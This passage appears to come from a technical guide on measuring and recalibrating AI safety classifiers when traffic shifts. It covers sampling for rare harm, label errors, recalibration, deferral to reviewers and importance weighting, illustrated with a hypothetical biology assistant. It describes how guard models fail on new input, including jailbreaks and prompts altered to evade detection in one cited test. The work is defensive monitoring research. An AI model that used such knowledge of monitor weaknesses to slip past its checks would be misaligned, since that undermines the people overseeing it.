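The divergence measures how much the two input distributions differ, counting only differences that a given family of classifiers can detect, and unlabelled samples are enough to estimate it. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single classifier in the family can reach on the source and target, so estimating it requires target labels. If a question about growing a virus is usually harmful in general chat and usually harmless in the biology assistant, no single classifier is accurate in both settings, and λ is large even though the divergence is the same as in the misuse world.

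Assuming covariate shift, meaning that the same request keeps the same chance of harm, does not by itself solve the problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives a counterexample in which points sit close together along a line. The source contains only the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target contains only the even-numbered ones, all labelled 1. No point changes its label, so covariate shift holds, and the two sets are spread almost identically along the line. Yet a classifier that is perfect on the source gets nearly every target point wrong. Long requests present a similar difficulty because they rarely recur word for word, so the assumption helps very little unless similar requests also have similar chances of harm.

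The same paper proves that no algorithm without target labels is guaranteed to succeed, even under covariate shift with a small divergence. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that the error in such cases can exceed one half with high probability. These are worst-case results, so they don't show that a classifier moved from chat to biology will do this badly.

### Narrowing down the cause

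The two worlds can both exist only if the label "harmful" depends on something besides the text of the request, such as the user's intent. Otherwise, identical requests would get identical labels. An expert who reads only the requests would label both worlds the same way, so a company that cares about intent has to show reviewers more, perhaps the rest of the conversation or the account's history. Even then, reviewers won't be able to decide some cases.

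The company should also check whether its policy has changed. Reviewers can relabel a few hundred old items under the current rules without seeing the old labels. If the new labels differ from the old ones more often than reviewers normally disagree with each other, there has been concept shift. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a signal that takes less work to collect. Language models that moderate content can answer "yes", "no", "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". A rise in "inconclusive definition" suggests that the policy doesn't cover the new material, while a rise in "inconclusive evidence" suggests that the model needs more context.

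Labeling 30 flagged requests chosen at random should be enough to tell the two worlds apart, since the company should find one or two harmful ones in the first and about 24 in the second. Telling the types of shift apart takes a larger sample. Under label shift, harmless requests score as they did before, so about 2% of them should be above the threshold. The pilot rules out label shift because the model flagged 90 of 1,000 harmless requests, or 9%. Under covariate shift, each narrow type of request should be as likely to be harmful as before. If half of the questions about growing viruses were harmful in general chat and only 2% are in the biology assistant, covariate shift is ruled out too. Labels that match a type of shift are weaker evidence than labels that contradict it, especially for harmful requests, since there are so few to compare.

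### Drawing a sample when harm is rare

At a base rate of 0.5%, finding 300 harmful requests to measure the miss rate takes about 60,000 random draws, and even that many leave some uncertainty. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, whose subject is when to trust an AI judge, use an exact upper bound that works here as well. It is the highest error rate at which k or fewer errors among n items would still have a probability of at least δ. With no errors, this becomes

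upper bound = 1 − δ^(1/n)

If the classifier missed none of 300 harmful requests, the bound on its miss rate would be 1.0% at δ = 0.05. If it missed 30, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate would be roughly 7 to 14%.

*Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) reports that Facebook got about 1,000 new labels a day for each policy area. In some areas as few as one item in 100,000 broke the rules, so on many days the sample contained no violations.

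The usual remedy, as when measuring calibration error, is to sample high-scoring items more often and count each label in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. Suppose the biology company labels 5,000 requests, half of them flagged:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in traffic | 9,405 | 90,595 |
| Requests labelled | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Requests that each label stands for | 3.76 | 36.2 |
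| Harmful requests expected in the sample | 120 | 1.4 |

If reviewers find 120 harmful requests in the first group and one in the second, the estimated total is 120 × 3.76 + 1 × 36.2, or about 488. That is a base rate of 0.49%, close to the true 0.5%. This design estimates the base rate as precisely as labeling about 14,500 randomly chosen requests would.

Sampling by score does much less for the estimate of the miss rate, because it finds harm mostly where the classifier already gives high scores. The single harmful request in the unflagged group stands for 36 misses, which puts the miss rate at 7%. If reviewers had found two, the estimate would be 14%, and if they had found none, zero. The company can label more requests just below the threshold, or pick some using a different signal such as user reports. Either works as long as every request has some chance of selection and the company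 records that chance.

### Pinterest's measurement system

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system of this kind that Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, has run daily for over a year. It estimates the share of views that went to content violating a policy. Each item gets a sampling weight

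w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

where C is the number of views that day, s is a risk score from an existing classifier, and ε is a small positive number that keeps low-scoring items in the draw. Pinterest sets both exponents to 1, so an item with twice the views is twice as likely to enter the sample. If p is an item's weight divided by the sum of all weights, and Y is 1 for a violation, then

estimated prevalence = Σ (C × Y / p) / Σ (C / p)

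with both sums taken over the sampled items. In an assistant where each request counts once, C is 1 throughout. Compared with sampling by views alone, using the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times in three policy areas.

A bad risk score makes the estimate noisier without biasing it, which is useful to a company that doesn't yet trust its classifier. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues made the scores much worse at separating violations from other content. The estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth, but its confidence interval widened by 63%.

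Relying too heavily on the score also causes trouble. In the same simulated population, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by about 46%. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sampled items were violations, yet the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1, because a handful of low-scoring items with enormous weights dominated the result. Pinterest watches for this with the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σ a)² / Σ a²

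where a is the weight of each label in the estimate, here C / p. For the biology company's 5,000 labels it is about 3,000, although they are worth 14,500 random labels for estimating the base rate. The formula takes no account of how many harmful items the sample contains, so Pinterest tracks that number as well.

### Errors in the labels

Pinterest can afford between 10,000 and 100,000 labels a day per policy area because a language model produces them, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. But labels contain mistakes, and when harm is rare, even a few can swamp the result. If a labeller recognises a share r of harmful items and wrongly marks a share f of harmless ones as harmful, then

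measured base rate = r × true base rate + f × (1 − true base rate)

With r = 90% and f = 1%, the biology company would measure 1.4% instead of 0.5%.

The effect on the estimated miss rate is far worse. Among the 2,500 unflagged requests, the labeller would correctly mark about one as harmful and wrongly mark about 25. Each marked request represents 36 requests, so the company would estimate a miss rate of 66% when the true rate is 10%. Before relying on such an estimate, the company should have a second expert check every unflagged request that the first labeller marked as harmful.

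When r and f are known, the company can reverse the formula:

true base rate = (measured base rate − f) / (r − f)

This recovers 0.5%. But if the company thought f was 0.5% when it was really 1%, it would get about 1.1%. Estimating a small f precisely takes many carefully checked harmless items. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure and, as a rule of thumb, applies the correction once f reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. It estimates r and f on items drawn the same way as the main sample, because a more convenient test set could contain easier cases.

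Dobi and colleagues compared several labellers with a single trained reviewer who was not a policy expert, using labels settled by experts as the ground truth. A majority vote of three such reviewers had an F1 score 3.4 points higher than the single reviewer's in one policy area and 2.7 points higher in another, so a single human label is fairly noisy. In the first area, Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall (the share of violations it found) was 4 points higher than the single reviewer's, and Claude Opus 4.6's was 14 points lower. A majority vote of three language models came within 1.8 points of the single reviewer's F1 in the first area and 0.6 points in the second. Newer models have replaced these, but the 18-point gap between the two models' recall is a good reason to retest the labeller whenever its model changes.

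Experts can also be wrong, or disagree about what the policy means. At Pinterest, experts reviewed the reference labels for the first policy area a second time before using them. The biology company faces a further risk if its guard and labeller are both language models, because both may rate harmless virology questions as harmful. The labels would then match the scores, and the guard would look well calibrated when it isn't. Having virologists label a few hundred of the flagged requests would reveal the problem.

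### Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Once the company has labels, it can fit a function that turns the classifier's scores into better probabilities, without changing the classifier. The two simplest methods work on the logit of the score s, z = log(s / (1 − s)).

Temperature scaling divides the logit by one number, the temperature T:

new score = 1 / (1 + exp(−z / T))

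The developer picks the T that makes the observed labels most probable. If T is above 1, scores move towards 0.5, which corrects overconfidence. With T = 2, for example, a score of 0.88 becomes 0.73. Because T is the only number to fit, a few hundred labels can be enough. Liu and colleagues fitted T on one small dataset and applied it to the others, and this still helped, mainly for scores on responses. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) used about 700 items to fit a temperature for each of six general-purpose language models acting as moderators, which reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Na reduced the error of a guard that was already fairly well calibrated from 4.3% to 1.5%.

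Temperature scaling cannot move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other. This matters less in Hu's data, where half of the items are harmful, than in a biology assistant where 95% of the flagged requests are harmless but may score above 0.5.

Platt scaling adds a second number, which can shift all the scores up or down:

new score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × z + b)))

If only the base rate had changed, from 5% to 0.5%, the right values would be a = 1 and b = −2.35, and a score of 0.7 would become 0.18. The number of harmful labels limits how well the company can estimate b. When harm is rare and a is known, the standard error of b is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of harmful labels. With 120 harmful labels, it is about 0.09, so the company would know the odds of harm to within about 20%. Platt scaling works less well if the relationship between score and harm has a different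 shape from the one it assumes, for instance if it is flat up to a score of 0.8 and then rises steeply.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the chance of harm never falls as the score rises. It looks for the non-decreasing function g that minimises

Σ (Y − g(s))²

The algorithm sorts the items by score and merges neighbouring groups whenever the lower-scoring group has the larger share of harmful items. If equally large groups have shares of 1%, 4%, 3% and 10%, it merges the middle two and gives both 3.5%. This flexibility requires more data. The error typically shrinks with the cube root of the number of labels, so halving it takes eight times as many labels. Platt scaling needs only four times as many when its formula is right, because its error then typically shrinks with the square root.

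Isotonic regression is a poor choice when almost no items are labeled harmful. It also assumes that risk never falls as the score rises, and Torabi and colleagues point out that classifiers at Facebook often broke this assumption. Simple binning gave most bins an estimate of zero because they contained no violations. The team used K bins, usually five to ten, and added 1/K of an imaginary violation and 1/K of an imaginary harmless item to each one. With five bins, a bin with no violations among 500 labels gets an estimate of 0.04%. For the rarest violations, Facebook reported an upper bound on prevalence instead of a single estimate.

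For the biology company, Platt scaling is a sensible start, with isotonic regression as a check on the flagged range, where there are 120 harmful labels. The precision it needs depends on how much worse a miss is than a wrong flag. If a miss is nine times as bad, the cutoff is a 10% chance of harm. Splitting the 2,500 flagged labels into five score ranges gives each range's share of harm to within about two percentage points, which is precise enough for that cutoff. If a miss is a thousand times as bad, the cutoff is about 0.1%. With one harmful request found among the 2,500 unflagged ones, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.2%, so the company still wouldn't know whether to flag them.

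The company could add its plentiful old labels from general chat to the new ones. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues analysed this kind of mix for training a classifier, giving target errors a weight α and source errors 1 − α. The gap between the weighted error and the true target error is at most (1 − α) × (½ × divergence + λ), so old labels help most when there are few new ones and the domains are alike. For the virus questions λ is large, so the company should rely on its new labels there.

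### A ranking that recalibration cannot repair

All three methods are monotone, as long as a is positive in Platt scaling. This means that a request that scored higher than another before recalibration never scores lower than it afterward. Recalibration can therefore correct the probabilities but can't improve how requests are ranked. Under temperature or Platt scaling, every threshold on the new scores flags the same requests as some threshold on the old scores.

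Suppose 1,000 virology questions score 0.9 and 20 of them are harmful, while 100 chemistry requests score 0.6 and 40 of them are harmful. Isotonic regression can't give the virology questions a lower score than the chemistry requests, so it merges the two groups and gives every request 5.5%. That matches the overall rate of harm but is too high for virology and too low for chemistry. If a miss counts as 9 units of loss and a wrong flag as 1, the company would let everything through and lose 540 units. With a separate calibrator for each subject, the scores would be 2% and 40%, and the company would flag only the chemistry requests and lose 240 units. Separate calibrators can change the order because they use information that the original score left out, but each needs its own labels.

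Tied scores are just as hard to separate. Na compared an ordinary guard with one that reasons before it gives a verdict, and 99.8% of the reasoning guard's scores were 0 or 1. When allowed to flag only 1% of harmless items, the reasoning guard kept about a tenth of its detection rate. A calibrator could change the top score from 1 to 0.6, but every request that had scored 1 would then score 0.6.

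Hu's results show that calibration error can be a poor guide to how well a model ranks items. Of the five models in the main comparison, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error, at 12.7%, but it missed 54% of harmful items. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items, and fitting a temperature did not change that rate.

### Passing uncertain items to a person or a larger model

Operators can let the guard decide the clear cases and send the rest to a human reviewer or a more expensive model. *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tested this with 18 guard models on 10 benchmarks. Before correction, the models' expected calibration error ranged from 6% to 28%. The three methods above brought it below 2.5% in most cases. When a guard with 2 billion parameters passed its uncertain cases to one with 8 billion,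 the pair's accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the larger guard's alone, at 55% less cost.

Most of that saving probably comes from deferral itself. Temperature scaling doesn't change how a guard's confidence scores rank the items, so with one small guard, an operator could defer the same items by choosing a suitable cutoff on the raw scores. Calibration makes it easier to choose the cutoff and to compare guards. Training a guard to be calibrated can do more, because it can change the ranking. In *UniGuard* (2026), a guard trained this way classified roughly three-quarters of test items without deferring, compared with roughly two-fifths for a version without the calibration training. The second version had a high F1 on the items it kept only because those items were easy.

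Human review helps more when the guard's confidence is low on the items it gets wrong. Averaged over Hu's models, sending the half of items with the lowest confidence to reviewers cut the error rate on the remaining items from 26% to 15%. For Qwen2.5-32B it fell from 13.6% to 4.4%, but for OLMo-2-7B it was still 24.7%. Few companies could review half of their traffic.

Bachar and colleagues trained a second model to predict when a language model's moderation decision is wrong, using its probabilities, its stated confidence and its "inconclusive" answers. On a text dataset moderated by GPT-4o mini, using these predictions to decide which cases a person should review reduced the combined cost of errors and reviews to $38. Using the best single measure of uncertainty cost $132, slightly more than the $127 cost of having no human review. Results on a harder set of videos were mixed, and with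 Qwen3-32B, sending cases to a person raised the cost from $42 to $47. The researchers set the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of an error, so review was worthwhile only when the model was probably wrong. Where a miss could contribute to a biological attack, review is worthwhile even when an error is much less likely.

An operator can also choose the cutoff so that automatic decisions meet a target error rate. Jung and colleagues start with the strictest confidence cutoff and relax it step by step, stopping before the upper bound on the error rate exceeds the target. They tested this on AI judges comparing summaries, using 500 labelled examples and aiming for at least 90% agreement with people. The method reached that level in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data, while judging 55.7% of the items. Taking GPT-4's confidence at face value reached it in only 42.0% of splits. The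 guarantee requires new items to come from the same distribution as the 500 examples, so it would not hold for biology questions if the labels came from general chat.

Deferring uncertain items doesn't catch harmful requests that the guard confidently scores as harmless. Some systems escalate suspicious items instead, which has the same limitation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), lightweight classifiers screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to ones that use more compute. Suppose the biology company sends its 9,405 flagged requests to a larger model, which confirms 90% of the harmful ones and clears 90% of the harmless ones. About 1,300 flags remain, and precision rises from 5% to 31%, but overall detection falls from 90% to 81%. If a miss counts nine times as much as a wrong flag, losses fall from 9,405 units to about 1,750, not counting the cost of running the larger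 model. But if a miss counts a thousand times as much, losses rise from about 59,000 to 96,000, and the company would do better to have people check the requests that the larger model would clear.

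## Reweighting old labelled data to match new inputs

The biology company has many thousands of labelled requests from general chat but few from biologists. If the same request is as likely to be harmful in the biology assistant as in general chat, the old labels are still right and only the mix of requests is wrong. The company can then correct the mix by giving each old request more weight if such requests are more common in the new traffic than in the old, and less if they are rarer. This method, called importance weighting, needs a sample of requests from the new domain, but the sample doesn't need labels.

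### From source error to target error

Let L(x, y) be the loss when the classifier judges item x and the true label is y, for example 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The target risk is the average loss on the new traffic:

target risk = Σ p_target(x) × p(y|x) × L(x, y)

The sum runs over every possible item and label. Under covariate shift, p(y|x) is the same in the source and the target. Multiplying and dividing by p_source(x) therefore gives

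target risk = Σ p_source(x) × p(y|x) × w(x) × L(x, y), where w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x)

This is an average over the source, so the company can estimate it by averaging w(x) × L(x, y) over its old labelled examples. If the weights are correct, the estimate is right on average.

In the biology example, suppose that harmless requests come in two kinds:

| Harmless requests | Share in general chat | Share in biology assistant | Weight | False-positive rate |
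|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 90% | 20% | 0.22 | 1% |
| Biology questions | 10% | 80% | 8 | 11% |

In general chat the overall false-positive rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11%, or 2%. With the weights it is 0.9 × 0.22 × 1% + 0.1 × 8 × 11%, or 9%. The company could have predicted the rise to 9% before labelling any requests from biologists. It can't tell which of the new requests are harmless, but 99.5% of them are, so the shares in all new traffic are close enough to the shares among harmless requests.

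The same weights can correct a calibration curve. In the earlier example of requests scoring 0.3, the riskier type fell from 50% to 10% of them and the safer type rose from 50% to 90%. Dividing each type's new share by its old share gives weights of 0.2 and 1.8. Since 50% of the riskier type and 10% of the safer type are harmful, the weighted share of harmful requests is 0.5 × 0.2 × 50% + 0.5 × 1.8 × 10% = 14%, which is the correct new value.

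### Estimating the weights with a second classifier

With two known groups, the company only has to count. Free text rarely repeats, so for individual requests it has to estimate the ratio. A common way is to train a second classifier to guess whether a request came from the source or the target. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, use the fact that the odds this classifier should give are

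P(target|x) / P(source|x) = (n_target / n_source) × p_target(x) / p_source(x)

where n_target and n_source are the numbers of items in its training data. The importance weight is therefore

w(x) = (n_source / n_target) × P(target|x) / P(source|x)

Suppose the company trains on 10,000 harmless requests from general chat and 2,000 from the biology assistant. Everyday questions make up 9,000 of the chat requests and 400 of the assistant requests, so the odds that an everyday question came from the assistant are 400 / 9,000, or 0.044. Multiplying by 10,000 / 2,000 gives the weight of 0.22. The remaining 1,000 chat requests and 1,600 assistant requests are biology questions, so their odds are 1.6 and their weight is 8.

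As Tibshirani and colleagues point out, a constant factor cancels when the weights are divided by their sum, so an operator can often skip the correction for sample size. The correction does matter if the operator clips the weights, or forces them into a fixed range. Clipping uncorrected weights to a range of 0.1 to 10 would raise the weight for everyday questions from 0.044 to 0.1, and the estimated false-positive rate would be 7.4% instead of 9%.

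The second classifier also has to be well calibrated, especially at probabilities near 1. Raising its probability from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the weight by about ten. When Tibshirani and colleagues used random forests, a method that averages many decision trees, about 2% of cases had an estimated probability of exactly 1 and therefore an infinite weight. They limited the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. Other methods skip the second classifier and directly choose weights that make the source resemble the target, for instance by matching averages.

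### How much the old data is still worth

The company has 1,000 harmless examples from general chat, of which 900 have a weight of 0.22 and 100 have a weight of 8. The formula that Pinterest uses for its labels gives

effective sample size = 1,000² / (900 × 0.22² + 100 × 8²) ≈ 155

The 100 biology questions carry 80% of the total weight, so the other 900 examples add little to the estimate. The standard error of the estimated false-positive rate is about 2.5 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for 1,000 requests drawn from the assistant. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 4 to 14%, while the pilot's 1,000 new labels narrowed it to 7 to 11%.

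Large weights on a few examples affect thresholds more than averages. To find the threshold that would flag 2% of harmless biology-assistant requests, the company sorts its old examples by score and counts down from the highest until it has passed 2% of the total weight. That is a weight of 20, or two and a half biology questions, so the threshold would depend almost entirely on the two or three highest-scoring ones.

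The formula for effective sample size is a rule of thumb because it ignores how the loss varies between items. Tibshirani and colleagues checked it on measurements of noise from aircraft wings. Over 5,000 random trials, results from the weighted data varied about as much as those from an unweighted sample of the effective size.

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, explain where the loss of information comes from. Correct weights always average 1 over the source. The average of their squares is a number d₂ that measures how far the target is from the source, and their variance is d₂ − 1. In the example d₂ is 6.44, and dividing 1,000 by 6.44 gives the effective sample size of 155. If no weight exceeds M and the loss lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ

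target risk ≤ weighted source risk + 2M log(1/δ) / (3n) + √(2 d₂ log(1/δ) / n)

For the company, M is 8, n is 1,000 and δ can be 0.05. The two extra terms are then 1.6 and 19.7 percentage points, so the bound on the false-positive rate is about 30%. This is far looser than the confidence interval because the bound has to hold for any distribution with the same M and d₂. No proof could remove the bound's dependence on d₂, because Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the error that grows with d₂.

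The weights often have no upper limit. Cortes and colleagues give an example in which the source and target are bell curves with the same centre, but the target's standard deviation is ten times the source's. A source sample contains only a few points far from the centre, but those points get enormous weights and determine the result. For bell curves, d₂ is finite only if the source's standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times the target's. In a two-dimensional classification experiment, importance weighting succeeded when the source's standard deviation was 0.75 times the target's. When it was 0.3 times the target's, the error stayed close to 50%, no better than guessing, even with 5,000 training examples.

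An operator can cap large weights, which reduces noise but adds bias. If the company cut the weight of 8 to 4, the effective sample size would rise from 155 to about 219, and the estimated false-positive rate would fall from 9% to 7.7%. Cortes and colleagues warn that capping does not always improve results.

### When old labels mislead

The derivation depends on p(y|x) staying the same, and reweighting can increase the error when it doesn't. Suppose that 0.1% of general chat messages are questions about growing viruses, and half of those questions are harmful. In the biology assistant's traffic, 5% of messages are such questions, but only 2% of them are harmful. Each virus question in the general chat data would get a weight of 50, because they are 50 times as common in the assistant's traffic. Reweighting the general chat data would give an estimate that 2.5% of the assistant's traffic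 is harmful virus questions, when the true figure is 0.1%. The unweighted data would give a much closer estimate of 0.05%.

The estimated false-positive rate would be too low, because it uses only requests that reviewers of general chat labelled harmless. It leaves out virus questions that they labelled harmful but that are innocent when a virologist asks them, and the classifier probably flags most of those.

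*Multiply Robust Estimation for Local Distribution Shifts with Multiple Domains* (Wilkins-Reeves, Chen and colleagues, 2024) offers a partial remedy. The method assumes covariate shift only within each segment of the population, such as a country or age group, and lets segments differ in any way. The biology company could reweight chat requests from university accounts to match assistant requests from university accounts. A segment may have few labels, and a few extreme weights can make its results very noisy. The method therefore starts from models trained on groups of similar segments, and penalises each segment's reweighted model for moving far from them.

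The source must also contain every kind of request that occurs in the target. If nobody in general chat asked about a certain laboratory technique, there is no old example to weight. The counterexample with odd and even points in the previous section fails this condition because no target point appears in the source. In practice, the estimate describes only the part of the new traffic that the old data covers, and a reader can't tell from the estimate that the rest is missing.

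The average weight can reveal that some new inputs have no counterpart in the old data. If 30% of the assistant's requests are of kinds that never occur in chat, the correct weights for the chat examples average 0.7 instead of 1. Dividing the weights by their sum hides this, so an operator should check the average first. The operator can also read the new requests that the second classifier rates most likely to come from the target, and send them to reviewers for labelling.

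### Training a model and checking one

Developers can use importance weights to train a classifier, and operators can use them to test and recalibrate a finished one. The evidence for the two uses differs.

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, studied how to weight training examples. If the model is too simple to match the truth, the density ratio is the best weight, given enough data. Such a model must make errors somewhere, and the weights push them towards inputs that are rare in the target. If the model can match the truth exactly, equal weights are best. With moderate amounts of data, the best weights lie between equal weights and the density ratio.

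Large neural networks can usually fit all their training examples, which leaves no errors for the weights to shift from some examples to others. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in photographs, and fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases. They gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights changed the networks' predictions early in training, but the effect had mostly gone after many passes through the data. Penalising large parameters restored some of the effect, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. These weights depended only on the label, but the explanation also applies to weights that depend on the input.

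Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a theory of why the effect of weighting fades once a network can separate its training data. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes newer methods, including importance tempering, whose developers report that it works in networks with more parameters than they need. Weights may therefore help a guard model's developer, but how much they help can depend on when training stops and how strong the regularization penalty is, both of which are unrelated to the shift.

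This problem does not arise when the classifier is already fixed. Its errors on the old examples don't change, and the weights only change how much each one counts. Fomin's failed reweighting isn't evidence against this use, because it applied only to training data. *JAWS* (Prinster, Liu and Saria, 2022) uses importance weights in a similar way to audit predictions. It estimates the probability that a prediction is off by more than a chosen tolerance, for example that a predicted radiation dose is more than 10% from the best one.

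Recalibration usually means fitting a very simple model. Platt scaling fits only two numbers, a and b, so it can't match every example, and the weights still affect the fit for the reason Shimodaira gives. The company would choose the a and b that make the old labels most probable, counting each label w(x) times. This is reasonable while it waits for new labels, if it can estimate the weights.

### Collapsed weights in guard-model embeddings

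To estimate weights for text, an operator usually gives the second classifier an embedding, the list of numbers a model uses to represent a text internally. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested this with four safety classifiers. The two small models, a fine-tuned DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, have 768 numbers per embedding, while Llama Guard 3 has 4,096 and ShieldGemma has 3,584.

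In Leong's design, reweighting starts when a drift monitor raises an alarm. The system fits a logistic regression to tell source embeddings from target embeddings, clips its odds to between 0.1 and 10, and uses them as weights on 300 calibration examples. It then adjusts the sets of labels that the classifier outputs, aiming for 90% coverage. Leong ran this on three kinds of new input: jailbreaks from public collections, paraphrased harmful prompts, and harmful prompts with automatically generated endings meant to evade detection. Each cell below gives the effective sample size and, in brackets, the change in coverage in percentage points compared with no weighting:

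| Classifier | Jailbreaks | Paraphrases | Evasive endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 88 (+16.0) | 46 (+39.0) | 206 (+2.0) |
| Text-Moderation | 300 (+2.0) | 300 (+0.5) | 300 (0) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 300 (+2.0) | 300 (+1.5) | 300 (+10.0) |
| ShieldGemma | 300 (+7.5) | 300 (+0.5) | 300 (+6.0) |

An effective sample size of 300 out of 300 is a sign of failure here. For three of the four classifiers, the logistic regression separated source from target perfectly. It gave every calibration example almost no chance of coming from the target, so nearly all the weights landed on the floor of 0.1. Equal weights don't change an average, and the system gave no error message. The small gains in these rows come at least partly from the formula, which gives the new item a fixed weight of 1 and so makes the label sets slightly larger. DeBERTa came close to the same failure on the evasive endings, with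 93% of its weights at the floor.

Checking the average weight would have revealed the problem, because it was about 0.1 and correct weights average 1. An operator should also count how many weights equal a clipping limit.

Leong then compressed the embeddings with principal component analysis, which replaces thousands of numbers with a few that keep most of the variation. With 32 numbers, the logistic regression could no longer separate the two samples perfectly. Coverage on the jailbreaks rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma had already reached 76.5% with the collapsed weights in the main experiment, so compression probably accounts for only about 13 points of its 20.5-point gain. The weights were sensitive to the choice of 32, collapsing again at 64 numbers for ShieldGemma and at 128 for both models. Llama Guard 3's effective sample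 size at 32 was only about 20, so its result depends on few examples.

A perfect separation can mean that the two kinds of text don't overlap, or that the logistic regression has memorised its training data. Leong checked for memorisation by randomly splitting harmless prompts into a false "source" of 300 and a false "target" of 200. On Text-Moderation's embeddings, the regression separated the two groups with 94% accuracy in training but did no better than chance on held-out prompts, and 30% of the weights fell to the minimum allowed. DeBERTa's weights did not collapse, although its embeddings are the same size, so the number of dimensions can't be the whole explanation. Leong did not run the test on Llama Guard 3 or ShieldGemma. Operators can easily run the same test, and should always judge the regression on held-out requests.

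The gains in coverage are weaker evidence than the diagnosis. All the calibration examples were harmless, and Leong labelled all the shifted ones harmful. A classifier that separates source from target in this data also separates harmless from harmful, so near-perfect separation partly reflects that difference. Reweighting harmless examples cannot show how harmful ones score. Coverage also rises when a classifier outputs "harmless" and "harmful" together more often, and Leong did not measure how often it did. Weighted coverage for DeBERTa on the jailbreaks reached 98.5%, above the 91% it had before the shift, which suggests that the prediction sets had become too large. The method did not guarantee coverage, because it used clipped odds without the correction for sample size and departed from the exact conformal procedure. Leong measured the gain from compression only on the jailbreaks.

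### Weighting by subject

Tibshirani and colleagues describe a way to avoid estimating ratios for complicated inputs. If a simple variable z has changed its distribution, and inputs with the same z look as they did before, then the weight depends on z alone:

w(x) = p_target(z) / p_source(z)

For the biology company, z could be the subject of a request, as in the two-group example. The company would have to sort requests by subject, which is much easier than judging whether they are harmful. Using the harm score as z would not help with recalibration, because harmful and harmless requests with the same score would get the same weight, so the share of harmful requests at each score would not change.

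Weighting by broad subject can miss a shift within a subject. Suppose that 90% of the harmless biology questions in general chat are homework, and the classifier flags 5% of them. The other 10% are about pathogens, and it flags 65% of those. Together they give the 11% in the table. If biologists ask about pathogens half the time, the false-positive rate in the assistant is 28%, but the two-group weights still predict 9%. Splitting biology into homework and pathogens corrects the estimate, but only ten of the 1,000 old examples are about pathogens, so each gets a weight of 40 and the effective sample size drops from 155 to about 56. The company would learn more by labelling a hundred new pathogen questions than by refining the weights on those ten.

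## Correcting for a changed rate of harmful requests

Reweighting by input assumes covariate shift. Under label shift, where only the share of harmful requests has changed, an operator can estimate the new share without labelling any new traffic, then correct every score by multiplying its odds by the same number.

Suppose the company adds its guard model to a second general chat product, whose users ask the same sorts of questions but misuse it less often. The guard flagged 6.4% of requests in the first product and flags 3.76% in the second.

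### From the flag rate to the base rate

Flags fall on harmful requests at the detection rate and on harmless ones at the false-positive rate, so the formula that Pinterest uses to correct for its labeller's mistakes also works for the guard's flags:

base rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

With the rates from general chat, 90% and 2%, this is (3.76% − 2%) / (90% − 2%), or 2%. The flag rate alone would be a poor estimate, since it is nearly twice the true figure. An analysis by Dobi and colleagues implies that, with these error rates, the flag rate overstates the base rate whenever fewer than 16.7% of requests are harmful.

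Lipton and colleagues derived the general version for any number of labels, which they call black box shift estimation because it uses only the classifier's outputs. A classifier's verdict ŷ depends only on the item x. If p(x|y) hasn't changed, the chance of each verdict for a given true label hasn't changed either. It follows that

p_target(ŷ) = Σ p_source(ŷ, y) × w(y), where w(y) = p_target(y) / p_source(y)

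with the sum taken over the labels y. The values of p_source(ŷ, y) form the confusion matrix C, which gives the share of source items with each combination of verdict and label. If μ lists how often each verdict occurs in the new traffic, the weights are w = C⁻¹μ. For the second chat product, the company has two equations:

0.045 × w(harmful) + 0.019 × w(harmless) = 0.0376

0.005 × w(harmful) + 0.931 × w(harmless) = 0.9624

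The solution is 0.4 for harmful requests and 1.03 for harmless ones. Harmful requests are 0.4 times as common as before, so their rate has fallen from 5% to 0.4 × 5% = 2%.

The method works even if the classifier is inaccurate or badly calibrated, as long as C has an inverse. With two labels, this only requires the detection rate to differ from the false-positive rate. With many harm categories, C may have no inverse, because the classifier may never give a rare category as its verdict. Lipton and colleagues suggest using average scores instead of verdicts, or merging categories. Sampling error can also produce a negative weight for a rare class. They set such weights to zero before retraining a classifier with the weights.

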